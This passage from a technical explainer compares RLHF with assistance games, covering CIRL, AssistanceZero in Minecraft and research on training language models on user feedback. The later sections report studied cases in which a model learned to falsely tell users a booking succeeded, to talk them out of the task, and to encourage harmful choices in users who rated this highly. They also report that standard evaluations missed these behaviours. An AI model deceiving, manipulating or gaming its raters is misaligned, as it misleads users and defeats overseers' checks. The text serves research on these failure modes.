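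RLHF gives a model less incentive to ask clarifying questions than an assistance game does, because annotators usually rate one reply at a time. A clarifying question gets credit only if annotators anticipate how much it will improve the next reply. RLHF also rewards answers that annotators believe are good, so a convincing false answer can score well. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so misleading them does not in itself increase the reward.

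The person has no reason to lie to an assistant that shares their reward. But the misreporting problem returns when several people want different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest future research on extending the game to such groups.

### From paperclips to Minecraft

If the model of the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a reinforcement learning problem with hidden information. Finding the best pair of policies is harder, because the plan must specify what the person would do for every possible goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, there are almost 10 million such plans for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant, but the games they could solve were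 still small.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. Assistants trained with PPO, the standard algorithm, built at most 7% of the house. Most of their actions early in training were mistakes, so they learned to do almost nothing.

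In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The table shows results with a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining planning with imitation of five human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
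|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. The comparison doesn't include RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought it would be too hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The experiment shows that large assistance games can be solved, but it doesn't show that they work better than RLHF.

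For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each message as an action. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge.

This would require a realistic model of users. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always explains things clearly might misread a real one who doesn't. The reward would also be harder to define, because a written task description leaves out much of what a user wants, while the plan in Minecraft specifies every block. The assistant could also learn to exploit the judge, as with any learned reward.

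### Learning to change the feedback

When users' ratings are the reward, a model can increase its reward by giving better answers or by influencing how users rate them. Influencing users can raise the reward within a single conversation, so it doesn't require the foresight needed to steer a retrained reward model.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that the users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users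 who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

The model learned to encourage such users even when only 2% of users rewarded it for this, while it continued to give the others appropriate advice. The KL-penalized objective helps explain why. Under this objective, the best policy for one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts, so if the model can tell from the prompt what kind of user is asking, the best reply is the same however rare such users are. Their rarity only means that the model has fewer examples to learn from.

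Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety data to the training, even as much as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

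The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old. The users were also language models, whose instructions determined what they would reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators about whether answers to factual and programming questions are correct. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. A conversation can also reveal a user's particular weaknesses.
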